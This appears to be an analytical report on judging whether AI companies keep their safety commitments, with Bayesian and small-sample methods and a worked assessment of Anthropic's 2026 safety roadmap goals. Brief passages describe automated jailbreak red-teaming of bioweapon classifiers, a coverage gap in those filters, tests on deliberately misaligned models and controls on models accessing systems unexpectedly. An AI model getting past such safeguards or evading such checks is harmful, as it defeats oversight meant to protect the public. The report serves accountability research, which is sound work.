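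Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the panel's members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises companies that publish their model weights and let customers add their own safety controls. The index also relies mainly on public information and can't verify companies' claims. None of this matters much for the finding on pause pledges, because anyone can check it against the published versions. The check is still worth doing, since "weakened or voided" covers both loosened and removed clauses.

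### When a revision is justified

A safety framework should change over time, because tests go out of date and companies learn that some risks are smaller or larger than they had thought. Karnofsky asks people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that change is bad or harmless. That is the right approach, provided the company publishes enough for outsiders to judge the revision.

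In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic loosened the schedule for comprehensive assessments, requiring one after every six months of accumulated improvements to a model instead of every three. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations. This reason is based on experience, and an outsider could test it by checking whether staff spent more hours on each assessment after the change.

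In the same revision, Anthropic changed its rule on models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Previously, a model that reached this ability automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Under the new rule, it triggered further tests and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer believed the ability, at the level it had first considered, warranted the stricter safeguards. This claim concerns how dangerous the models are, so it needs published evidence about the risk.

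The case for dropping the pause commitment in 2026 rests mostly on competition and on what Anthropic had learned about the effects of its own policy. Neither reason involves new knowledge about how dangerous its models are. Both can still be good reasons, but an outsider needs different evidence to assess them, such as which competitors lack which safeguards and what Anthropic would have lost by pausing.

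The evaluator can also compare the date when the company learned the new fact with the dates of the revision and of the next model that the old clause would have affected. A change that arrives with the model it exempts, like OpenAI's clarification, deserves more suspicion than one made long before. Karnofsky had argued for Anthropic's change for about a year, which counts in the company's favour. But its leaders thought models were reasonably likely to reach the higher thresholds within two years, so the old promise could soon have applied.

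To show that a revision is justified, a company should publish:

- the old and new texts, with every change marked and the old version still online;
- the reason and the evidence for each clause that it loosens or removes;
- any current or planned model that the old clause would have delayed;
- its results against both texts for at least a year after the change;
- the circumstances in which it would restore the old clause.

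Anthropic already does part of this. It promises to record the differences between versions, and its two delay clauses partly specify when it would return to stricter conduct. However, it gave no reason for removing radiological and nuclear risks, and its rules allow it to publish a new version on the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders no time to object. A 30-day notice period would cause little trouble for most changes. In an emergency, the company could skip it and explain why afterwards.

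## Reaching a verdict from few observations

Many of the methods described so far come from fields with plenty of data. Mian and Sufi compared 957 cities and Zou studied 1,193 monitoring sites, but only six companies signed the White House accord. If a company releases two major models a year, an evaluator has only two chances in that year to see whether it tests before release. Most of the evidence also comes from the company itself. An evaluator can still reach a verdict, but the verdict will depend less on regression and more on reasoning about individual checks.

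### What five, twenty and a hundred observations can show

Suppose a company has tested every model it has released since its promise. A company that usually skips some tests could also have this perfect record by chance. The second column of the table shows the underlying testing rate at which that would happen about 5% of the time.

| Models, all tested | Rate that could still produce this record | Methods that work | Main limit |
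|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | Dated records of each model, Bayes' rule | Can't separate a change from an existing trend |
| 20 | 86% | Also before-and-after comparisons, and a simple time-series regression if the change is large | Likely to miss small changes and slow fading |
| 100 | 97% | Also regressions with several terms and a comparison group | Unrelated events and biased records can still mislead |

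The calculation treats every model as a separate decision. If one manager approved testing for all five models on the same day, the five results provide little more evidence than one would.

Before-and-after comparisons are also weak with five observations. Suppose the company spent fewer hours testing each of the two models before its promise than any of the three after it. If the five models had come in random order, this would happen one time in ten. That is the strongest result possible with two models before and three after, and it falls short of the one in twenty that researchers usually require.

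Researchers in special education often study one pupil at a time, so they have rules for small samples. In a typical design they introduce a teaching method, withdraw it and introduce it again, measuring the pupil throughout. *Single-Case Designs Technical Documentation* (Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2010) requires at least three demonstrations of an effect at three different times, so a single before-and-after comparison fails. Designs of this kind also need at least five measurements in each phase, or three for a pass "with reservations".

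These minimums are partly convention. Kratochwill and colleagues acknowledge that the rule of three demonstrations has no formal basis, and CEC Division for Research (2021), a body of special education researchers, objected to the five-measurement rule partly because it could harm participants. The standards also require the researcher to control when the method starts and stops, which no outside evaluator of an AI company can do.

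Repetition still helps here, because companies joined the 2023 White House commitments in three groups over a year. If outside testing began in each group soon after that group signed, a single event such as a new law would be a poor explanation. The evidence would be suggestive at best, because the groups differed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July 2023 signatories scored higher because the commitments suited their existing business practices.

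Published advice on how many observations an interrupted time series needs varies widely, and the 12 months on each side of the interruption suggested earlier fall within that range. *Evaluating the impact of the National Health Insurance Fund oncology benefits package* cites one minimum of three observations on each side and another of 50 in total. *A knowledge translation tool improved osteoporosis disease management in primary care* gives 20 on each side as the general recommendation.

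Simulations suggest that no single number of observations is right for every study. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* concludes that the method can work with few observations but is difficult to use when there are several interventions or the effects aren't linear. Both problems are often present at AI companies. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, tried series of 10 to 100 periods and found that changes had to be larger to be detected in shorter series. Changes far from the middle of the series were also harder to detect.

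When a short series shows no clear change, the evaluator should record "not detected" instead of "no effect". *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* warns that a non-significant result from too small a study doesn't necessarily mean there was no effect.

### Updating a judgement with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a single check should move a judgement. In terms of odds:

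odds after the check = odds before it × (probability of the result if the change is lasting ÷ probability of the result if it is not)

The probabilities in this example are invented. An evaluator starts at 50% that a reported change is lasting, or odds of 1 to 1. A later check finds the practice still running. If the change is lasting, that result has a probability of 0.9, since even a lasting practice can be interrupted. If it isn't, the probability is 0.3, since a temporary contract might not have ended yet. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. A second, independent check with the same result brings them to 9 to 1, or 90%.

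The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Starting probability | Chance of passing if lasting | Chance of passing if not | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 90% |
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% | 69% |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 92% | 97% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 69% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

A failed check shifts the odds more than a passed one here. A failure has a probability of 0.1 if the change is lasting and 0.7 if it isn't, so it divides the odds of a lasting change by seven. If a company passes one check and fails the next, the probability that its change is lasting is 75% after the pass and 30% after the failure.

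Fairfield and Charman's *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (2017) applies this reasoning to single cases in political science. They suggest trying several starting points, or publishing only the ratio so that readers can supply their own. They warn that such numbers are partly arbitrary, and think the method is mainly useful for finding where people disagree. For example, if two evaluators put the chance that a temporary practice passes at 0.3 and 0.6, they should find out when the contract ends.

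The step from 75% to 90% fails if the checks are not independent. Suppose the second check is just reading the same test log a week later. Any practice that passed the first time will almost certainly pass again, whether or not it is lasting, so the ratio is about 1 and the probability stays at 75%. If the second check comes six months later but the contract might still be running, a temporary practice might have a 0.6 chance of passing again. The ratio is then 1.5, and the probability rises to 82%.

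Two sources may not be independent. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an informant whose story matches a news article published months earlier, perhaps because the informant had read it. Likewise, a company's report and a newspaper story based on it count as roughly one piece of evidence.

When a company reports on itself, Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the fact that it made the statement as the evidence, rather than assuming the statement is true. The evaluator estimates how likely the company would be to say "we test every model" if the practice had lasted, and how likely if it hadn't. If those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.8, the statement raises a 50% probability that the practice has lasted to only 54%. A company may be likely to make the statement after the practice has ended even without any dishonesty, since a press officer may not know that a contract has ended.

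They also advise comparing specific explanations instead of "lasting" and "not lasting". In the next table, three explanations start out equally likely.

| | Lasting change | One-off contract, now ended | Kept up only while measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing an announced check | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability after passing it | 47% | 5% | 47% |
| Chance of passing an unannounced check | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
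| Probability after passing it instead | 75% | 8% | 17% |

The announced check nearly rules out the one-off contract as an explanation, but it can't distinguish a lasting change from good behaviour during an inspection. An evaluator who grouped all the "not lasting" explanations together and gave them a 0.3 chance of a pass would have missed this.

### Separating reasoned from opportunistic deferrals

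When a company postpones work, people may agree that it is late but disagree about whether the delay was justified. It helps to check whether the company gave notice before the due date, stated a reason, set a new date, provided interim protection, and launched nothing that depended on the missing work. A justified delay can still fail any one of these criteria, and an unjustified delay can meet it.

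| Criterion | Opportunistic deferral that meets it | Reasoned deferral that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the due date | The company gives notice the day before, having known for three months | Testers discover a serious fault in their method on the last afternoon |
| Stated reason | "To ensure the highest quality", which would fit any delay | The company can't describe a security flaw until it has fixed it |
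| New date | The company has already moved the date twice | An outside laboratory has to repair its equipment and can't say when it will finish |
| Interim protection | The company adds a filter that nobody has tested | The late work is a summary of finished tests, so the delay needs no extra protection |
| No launch that depended on the missing work | The company had no model ready to launch anyway | The company releases an urgent fix for a dangerous fault before full testing |

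The counterexamples show that the evaluator also needs the date when staff first knew about the problem, a reason specific enough to check, the number of earlier postponements, a test of the interim protection, and the launch plan as it stood before the delay.

The launch criterion deserves the most weight, because a company that postpones its tests but not its launch leaves users with the risk.

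A workable rule is to call a deferral reasoned if it meets all five criteria or the company gives evidence for each exception, and opportunistic if the company launched without completing the deferred work and without protection that had been shown to work, unless waiting would have been more dangerous. In every other case, the evaluator should write "deferral, reasons not shown". "Opportunistic" means that the company gained from the delay, which is easier to establish than what its managers intended.

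### Verdicts and the minimum evidence for each

Kratochwill and colleagues first ask whether a study's design could have revealed an effect, and only then whether it did. An evaluator can likewise begin by asking whether the record could have revealed a lapse. If no model has come out since the deadline, a clean record of pre-release testing is no evidence that the practice lasted.

The verdicts "met", "not met" and "not shown" may be enough for an event commitment. Continuing commitments and missed dates need more categories, and a mixed case can have more than one verdict.

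| Verdict | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Lasting change | Two independent checks passed after the deadline, one of them unannounced and one covering the next major release, plus a standing rule with staff and budget |
| Partly lasting change | The same two checks, showing a practice still above the baseline but below its level at the deadline |
| Pull-forward | A schedule that had placed the work later, or a surge and a matching dip that appear under every plausible baseline |
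| Reasoned deferral | Original and new dates, with all five criteria met or evidence for each exception |
| Opportunistic deferral | Original and new dates, and a launch without the missing work, proven protection or an urgent safety reason |
| Deferral, reasons not shown | Original and new dates |
| One-off measure | Evidence that the measure ended, and a later occasion when nobody repeated it |
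| Kept up only while measured | Comparable records from inside and outside the measurement window |
| Commitment changed | Both dated texts, with the company's conduct scored against each |
| Not shown | The practice should have left evidence by now, and the company hasn't provided any after a request |
| Too early to say | No occasion has yet arisen that could reveal a lapse, and the evaluator has named the next check date |

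The standing rule in the first row comes from the top level of the structural-depth scale. Two checks are fewer than the three demonstrations that Kratochwill and colleagues require, and they bring the invented company only to 90%. Waiting for a third check could take another year, so two is a reasonable minimum as long as the published verdict includes the number of checks.

"Not shown" should not be treated as partial proof of noncompliance, because silence is stronger evidence for some practices than for others. A company that protects its model weights well may have security reasons to say little about how. If such a company stays silent with probability 0.7 and a company with poor protection does so with probability 0.95, silence lowers the estimated probability of good protection only from 50% to 42%.

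A reward for outsiders who report flaws is different, because it works only if people know about it. Suppose the probability of silence is 0.1 for a company that offers a reward and 0.95 for one that doesn't. Silence then lowers the probability that a company offers one from 50% to about 10%. This is why Wang and colleagues were surprised that eight of their 16 companies scored zero on outside reporting.

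Secrecy doesn't fully excuse a company from disclosing how it protects model weights. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on protecting them, so some disclosure must be possible. An evaluator can ask for a similar level of detail or ask the company to let an outside assessor check its protections confidentially.

### Agreement between raters

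Two careful people can read the same record and reach different verdicts. The vague wording of the 2023 commitments was a main reason why Wang and colleagues' two scorers agreed on only 75.6% of their first scores. Kratochwill and colleagues cite a minimum of 80% to 90%, or at least 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

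Scorers tossing coins would agree half the time, so 75.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.51. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each scorer awards a point, so it could give a different figure. Group discussion made the final scores more reliable than the first ones, but one person's unreviewed scores would be a weak basis for an accusation.

High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about failures. If two raters judge the same 20 commitments and each finds one failure, but not the same one, they agree on 18 verdicts (90%) but on neither failure. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes a measure for this, the proportion of specific agreement, which is calculated separately for each category. In this example, it is zero for "not met".

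The same imbalance makes kappa hard to interpret. In *Development, inter-rater reliability and feasibility of a checklist to assess implementation (Ch-IMP)*, two raters applied a checklist to 27 research reviews. On one item they agreed on 89% of the reviews, but kappa was only 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.89.

Small samples make every such measure of agreement uncertain. Vanbelle and colleagues use an example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of babies' heart rates as normal or abnormal. Their agreement, measured by kappa, is 0.45, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.67. It rises to 0.75 without one obstetrician who called recordings abnormal nearly twice as often as the others. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate that a similar study would need 144 cases with three raters, or 95 with eight, to estimate an agreement rate of about 80% to within 5 percentage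 points either way.

Evaluating the White House accord means judging six companies on six milestones, for a total of 36 verdicts. *Dementia service readiness in Pakistan* also had 36 ratings, covering six provinces and territories on six criteria. Its researchers decided that a kappa calculated from so few ratings would mislead more than inform, so they reached their ratings through structured discussion and disclosed that choice.

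That is a sensible reason to omit kappa, but the evaluator should still report the disagreements. Two raters should judge every milestone separately, supporting each verdict with a source and a quotation, as Wang and colleagues' scorers did. The evaluator can then publish both first verdicts beside the agreed one. If the raters disagreed because of the wording, the company should get the benefit of the doubt this time, and the evaluator should clarify the counting rule before the next check.

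### The costs of error and the next check date

A false accusation damages a company's reputation and may lead other companies to disclose less. Wrongly clearing a company leaves users and officials relying on a practice that has stopped. Waiting for more evidence avoids both errors for now, but waiting is also risky, especially if a launch is near.

An evaluator can set thresholds by giving each outcome a cost. In an invented example, wrongly clearing a company costs 3, wrongly reporting a lapse costs 1, and waiting costs 0.4. If p is the probability that the change is lasting, the expected costs are:

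- clear the company: 3 × (1 − p)
- report a lapse: 1 × p
- wait: 0.4

Clearing the company has the lowest expected loss when p is above about 87%, reporting a lapse does when p is below 40%, and waiting does in between. In the Bayesian example, the evaluator should therefore wait after one passed check (75%) and clear the company after two (90%). If a launch next week raised the loss from waiting to 0.7, the evaluator would clear the company above 77%, report a lapse below 70%, and wait only in between.

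People will disagree about these costs, so the evaluator should publish them before the check. The thresholds don't replace the minimum evidence in the table of verdicts. A 30% probability that a practice lasted is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the company skipped any particular test.

The next check should take place when a lasting change would look different from the other explanations. One week after the deadline, the probability of passing might be 0.95 if the change is lasting and 0.9 if it isn't, so a pass would raise a 50% probability that the change is lasting to only 51%. At the first major release after a temporary contract ends, those probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.1, and a pass would raise the 50% to 90%. The evaluator should find out when contracts, budgets and outside reviews end, wait for a release after those dates (or until a fixed latest date if none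 comes), and choose the exact day at random where possible.

For the accord, every milestone was "too early to say" on 4 December 2026 unless a company had already completed it. According to CNA, companies must announce by 31 December a process concerning controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A check on 1 January could confirm the announcement, but only later records could show whether staff apply the controls. The verdict "too early to say" should expire at the next check. If a company has released a major model by then and provides no record when asked, the verdict becomes "not shown".

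## A worked assessment of Anthropic's dated safety goals in 2026

Anthropic keeps a public list of dated safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and logs its changes to them. It introduced the roadmap in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which also dropped the old pause commitment. Between May and October, the company moved five goals from the list to an archive, *Previous goals* (2026), as completed or retired. The archive keeps each goal's earlier wordings, so outsiders can compare them.

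A company that publishes only its current goals can postpone one without leaving a public record. Anthropic's log makes its deferrals easier to find than other companies', so the delays described below are not evidence that it is worse at meeting its dates than a rival. It is unconfirmed whether any rival publishes a comparable log. Anthropic's roadmap expresses the company's hope that other developers will publish their own goals, which suggests that it didn't consider this common practice. Before comparing companies, an evaluator should look for a dated log at each one and enter "not shown" where there is none.

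### Goals that the company may change

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy a plan of action and not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it, including the roadmap, at any time. Anthropic did attach some consequence to failure, though. Williams and Freund note that the company describes the goals as "ambitious but achievable" and says that falling short would "reflect poorly".

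In the roadmap, Anthropic also makes two continuing commitments about the list of goals. It will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't carry it out, and it will set new goals whenever it achieves the old ones. Outsiders can check both commitments against the log, but they can't see some details because Anthropic redacts the public version. Anthropic's full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, see the whole text.

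The table splits the five archived goals into seven dated results. The first three rows belong to one goal, which Anthropic called "moonshot" security research.

| Goal | Original date | Changed date | Result Anthropic reported | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose long-term security projects | 1 Apr 2026 | None | Two projects chosen and begun by 2 April | Both projects, with new dates |
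| First phase of a study of extreme security | 15 May 2026 | 30 Sept 2026 | "Broadly achieved", without a focus on physical security | Anthropic is putting the controls it listed into use |
| Prototype that ties outputs to a model's weights | 30 Sept 2026 | None | Achieved | Signing of all internal model output |
| Data-retention report | 1 Apr 2026 | None | Finished on 29 March | A project on certain future models, with no public date |
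| Policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared met by 8 July | Two new policy goals, set on 19 October |
| Internal red-teaming | 1 Jan 2027 | None | Completed on 6 October 2026 | No stated schedule for further runs |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 Oct 2026 | None; retired on 19 October | Partly carried out | Updates to the public text; routine oversight of training data has stopped |

The shift share does not help assess these goals, because each specifies a result and a date. The verdicts rest on dated texts and on Anthropic's own account of its work. High confidence means less than a one-in-ten chance that better records would overturn the verdict, moderate confidence means up to one in three, and low confidence means a higher chance. These probabilities are judgements rather than calculations.

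### The security projects

On 2 April Anthropic set a goal of exploring how its main workflows would operate under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical controls. The first phase, due on 15 May, was an inventory of the components it would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May Anthropic postponed this deadline by 138 days, to 30 September.

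Anthropic did this because it wanted the same people to speed up work on another goal, "Leveling up across the board", a long list of ordinary security improvements due in July 2027. It expected more safety benefit from that work over the following months.

The deferral does well on the five criteria. Anthropic gave notice ten days early, stated a specific reason and set a new date, which it didn't move again. The inventory and cost analysis provide no protection by themselves, so delaying them required no interim safeguards, and no model release depended on them under the roadmap. Under the February version of the goal, Anthropic also had six months from a 1 April start to answer the key questions, and 30 September is just inside that period.

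In the same log entry, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. A critic could argue that it put the study off because it expected an unwelcome or useless answer. But by October Anthropic had gone further than the first phase required. It had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon.

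The verdict is a reasoned deferral, with moderate confidence. The missing evidence is a dated record of the improvements the transferred staff completed between May and September. If work on "Leveling up" went no faster in those months, Anthropic's reason for the deferral fails and the entry should change to "deferral, reasons not shown".

On 29 July, according to the log, Anthropic corrected the due date from 15 to 30 September and called the earlier date a typo. A saved copy of Anthropic's roadmap page from May shows that this was not a second change to the deadline, because the page already gave 30 September in its log and 15 September only in the goal's heading.

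Whether "broadly achieved" is accurate depends on how the first phase is read. Anthropic says it created the inventory and studied the systems that would take longest to change, which covers most of what the phase promised. It also says it did not focus on physical security controls, "in favor of other work". On a narrow reading, nothing due in September was missing, because those controls belonged to the project as a whole and the first phase only had to list what was needed. On a wider reading that includes physical security, Anthropic finished only the computing half of the study.

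On the day it closed this goal, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to "Leveling up", and linked the addition to its growing number of data centres. The change could still postpone part of the physical work by nine months, from 30 September 2026 to 1 July 2027. To settle this, Anthropic would need to say publicly whether the new items include the controls it left out. Until then, the fair entry is "delivered by the revised date except for physical security", again with moderate confidence.

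The second project was a prototype for checking that an output came from a particular set of model weights. Without such a check, an intruder could alter a model after training without anyone noticing. Anthropic kept the original date and reports that the prototype runs on its live systems. While building it, the company began signing all its internal model output, which exposed one harmless fault.

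Anthropic renamed the technique from "provable inference" to "inference verification", saying the old name suggested too narrow a method. The new name is also a weaker claim, because a system can give good assurance without proving anything. The goal in the April text was for outputs to be signed "reliably, provably". The prototype meets that goal (moderate confidence), though this assessment would be overturned if the system failed to detect swapped weights in an independent test. The signing is the better candidate for a lasting change because it runs all the time. It is too early to tell whether it will last, but a check in mid-2027 could look for gaps in the record.

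### Two documents delivered on time

Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", which means it doesn't keep their conversations. This protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. The February goal was an internal report on how different retention rules could improve safety, followed within six weeks by a new public goal or an announcement that Anthropic wouldn't set one.

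Staff sent the report to the company's leadership on 29 March, three days early. On 5 May, also on time, Anthropic announced that it would not set a new goal. It said it was working on a major project on retention for certain future models and that its internal processes would keep the work moving without a public date.

That explanation fits a little awkwardly with Anthropic's description of the whole roadmap as a "forcing function" that helps its departments work together. On the least favourable reading, the company completed a report on time so that it could drop a difficult subject. Outsiders can't read the report or see a deadline for what follows, and a report counts only as a plan on the scale of structural depth. The lack of a visible next deadline also goes against the promise to set new goals, unless Anthropic meant only that it would refill the list as a whole from time to time.

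The report counts as "met", with high confidence, because the goal required little and Anthropic would gain little by inventing a completion date. It is too early to say whether retention practice changed. Anthropic promised to explain its thinking publicly. New retention terms that apply to a named model would be evidence of a real change, and if none have appeared by 30 June 2027, an evaluator should ask where the project stands.

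Anthropic met its policy goal on time. The goal was to "develop and share" ambitious proposals for managing AI risks by 1 July, and The American Bazaar (2026) reported on 11 June that Anthropic had shared the document in question, its Advanced AI Framework. The delivery looks a week late in Anthropic's log because the company did not mark the goal as complete until 8 July.

The framework's contents fit the goal fairly well. The goal described requirements that become stricter as risk increases. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents the framework as a roadmap that begins with transparency and independent evaluation and extends to government power to block dangerous releases. The fit is weaker in geographic scope, because the goal concerned risks "globally" and the framework is written mainly for the US federal government, though Anthropic invites other countries to adapt its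 recommendations.

The goal also committed Anthropic to advocating for proposals of this kind, and people dispute how well it has done so. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. Given how much state law it would override, he did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Someone who judges Anthropic's progress on the goal by the bill may therefore be less impressed than someone who judges it by the framework.

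The verdict is "met", with high confidence about the date and moderate confidence about the content. It would change if lobbying records showed that Anthropic had worked against the framework's main proposals. The successor goals did not appear until 19 October, 103 days after Anthropic closed the old goal.

### Red-teaming that finished early

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method by 1 January 2027 that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. The method would attack classifiers, the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In February, Anthropic said it was only moderately confident of success because this was a research problem.

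Anthropic finished work on this goal 87 days early. It compared an automated system with the bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September 2026, using 24 pairings of eight bounty questions with three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairings and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

On these figures the result is impressive, but the test differs from the goal in two ways. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the reported comparison covers only biological ones. The goal also set the combined abilities of all participants as the standard, but the comparison uses the best single submission for each pair. Suppose participants found ten different jailbreaks for one question, and the system found one that was better than any of them. The system would win that pair, but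 a company that relied on it alone could leave the other ten open. Anthropic's counting rule called for a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and Anthropic judged that they were. Nobody outside the company can repeat that judgement until it publishes the method, which it said in October it planned to do.

Good red-teaming of a filter also can't reveal where the filter isn't running. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in classifier coverage, which the company disclosed in August and had not noticed earlier. The Next Web covered the same report under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap doesn't count against the red-teaming goal, which never covered such gaps, but it limits how much safety the goal could provide.

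The goal is "met early", with moderate confidence. Confidence would rise to high if the promised account showed that the system had found most of the distinct jailbreaks in the bounties. Results on chemical weapons would also help. A poor result on either would change the verdict to "partly met".

Early completion here isn't a pull-forward, since no later work was dropped to make room for it. But it is unclear whether the practice will last, because Anthropic removed the goal without setting a harder one, even though the goal's text referred to staying ahead of state-backed attackers. A lasting practice is plausible because an automated system is easy to run again. If Anthropic runs it on the next generation of classifiers before release, that would be evidence that the practice has lasted.

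### The retired constitution goal

Anthropic's goal due on 1 October was to make its checks against Claude's Constitution, the document describing how its Claude models should behave, more systematic. The goal had several parts, which had different outcomes.

| Part of the goal | Anthropic's account on 19 October |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Done, and will continue |
| Assess each new model's behaviour, partly by interpretability (methods for examining a model's internal workings) | Done, and reported in recent system cards |
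| Test those assessments on deliberately misaligned models | Done, but less extensively than intended |
| Oversee a representative sample of training data and rewards | Done at first, no longer routine |

Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after its due date and, to its credit, did not mark it as completed. Anthropic says the oversight process found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and a recent repeat on another sample again flagged nothing. The company says it is still considering which goals are most effective for alignment.

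Dropping a redundant check can be sensible, since the staff time may do more good elsewhere. But a clean result is weak evidence if the check misses many faults. The February text covered only serious inconsistencies that Claude could detect. Suppose, as an invented example, that the data have a 50% chance of containing a serious fault. A clean result lowers that chance to 17% if the process would flag such a fault 80% of the time, but only to 41% if it would flag it 30% of the time. Anthropic's update doesn't give a detection rate or the sample size.

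Events in August are the best argument against stopping. Anthropic had a Claude model review part of its August Risk Report and published the criticisms. According to The Next Web, one criticism was that a mechanism for excluding data from training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. An article on the trading site Webull describes another bug, which caused the model Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviours directly. Anthropic said it caught and fixed this bug during training.

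These cases are consistent with both sides of the argument. The ordinary reviews may be enough, as Anthropic says, if they caught the faults. But if the oversight process never looked for faults of this kind, its clean results are weak evidence about the data. A list of known faults, with the date and the review that caught each, would show which explanation is right.

METR's review of another part of Anthropic's safety reporting gives some reason for caution about the company's internal evidence in general. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that a survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. The survey covered a different subject, but a statement that the company looked and found nothing raises the same questions about how many items it examined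 and what it was looking for.

Anthropic had also changed the goal's wording on 10 July. It had first promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". Under the new wording, the 90 days start when the company deploys a model trained on the updated text. If Anthropic changed the text internally on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 August, the public version would be due on 30 May under the old wording and on 30 October under the new one. Anthropic called the change a clarification, which is right if "relevant" had always meant updates to models in use. On the plainer reading of the old wording, the change loosened the deadline.

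Anthropic's goals need separate verdicts. Anthropic reports that it still publishes the Constitution and assesses new models, but it wrote in February that its assessments were already fairly similar to what it was promising, so the assessment goal may have added little to existing practice. The routine oversight of training data did not last, and confidence in that is high because Anthropic itself says so. Its retention ratio as a routine practice is zero, whether or not stopping was justified.

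"Partly met" is the better entry for the goal as a whole on 1 October, with moderate confidence. The alternative is "not met", and the choice depends on when the oversight stopped, which the log doesn't record. Anthropic promised to describe the process in its Risk Reports, so those are the first place to look for the date. The retirement is not a deferral, because Anthropic set no new date. If Anthropic brings the oversight back under a new goal, an evaluator should link that goal to the original date of 1 October 2026 instead of starting a new record.

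### The score on original and revised dates

| Way of counting | Results met | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original dates | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Revised dates | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Revised dates, without the retired goal | 6 of 6 | 100% |

On the original dates, Anthropic meets 5 of 7 goals, with only the first phase of the security study and the constitution goal falling short. This score counts its choice of projects as on time, although the choice was due on 1 April and complete "by April 2nd". On the revised dates, the first phase is also met, which raises the score to 6 of 7. If the first phase must include the physical controls, the score is 5 of 7 on either set of dates.

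The last row is the most misleading, because removing a goal that fell short raises the score as much as meeting it would. An outsider who reads only the current roadmap could leave out such a goal without noticing. Seven results are too few for the percentages to predict much. Meeting five of the seven goals on time is a respectable record, given that the company called them ambitious.

The score measures whether Anthropic met its goals on time. The data-retention report and the policy proposals rank lowest on the structural-depth scale, and none of the seven results has yet had the two later checks required for a verdict of "lasting change". The list has shrunk from seven goals on 5 May to five on 19 October, and the alignment section no longer has any dated goals. But the roadmap still lists systematic alignment audits among the things Anthropic expects to be doing by the time its models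 can automate research, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027.

Little of this reached the press. EconoTimes covered the October update in *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), with a headline about a newly announced goal instead of the retired one. One article isn't proof, but it fits what Jiang and colleagues found about climate targets that companies quietly dropped.

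Mowshowitz has been more willing to credit Anthropic's candour. In *Anthropic Risk Report* he writes that he was wrong to be skeptical of the company's periodic reports, because it revealed alarming facts that it had no duty to disclose. The company can be credited for its log too, because without those entries nobody outside would know that the data oversight had stopped.

### The goals still open

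As of 24 November, the log had no entry later than 19 October. Of the five open goals, three date from February and still have their original due dates, and the other two are the new policy goals.

| Goal | Due | Difficulty in the wording | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 Dec 2026 | Anthropic decides which document counts | A published text that covers funding, access and independence, the topics the goal names |
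| Fully automated investigation of attacks | 1 Jan 2027 | "Minimal or no human involvement", at first for cyber attacks on some products | The share of cases closed without staff, the error rate and the products covered |
| "Eyes on everything" inside the company | 1 Jan 2027 | The heading promises only "moving toward" it | A list of critical activities, the share with central records, and any interruptions |
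| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 Jan 2027 | An explanation for publishing nothing also counts | Whether there is a proposal or only an explanation |
| "Leveling up across the board" | 1 July 2027 | "A strong majority" of a list that has since grown | The share completed, with and without the items added in October |

An evaluator should set the counting rules now. The evaluator could fairly propose three quarters of the items as the threshold for "a strong majority", and Anthropic could object before the result is known. A useful rule for the monitoring goal would require records of every critical training run, with AI analysis in operation, by 1 January. Anthropic could otherwise satisfy "moving toward" with almost any progress.

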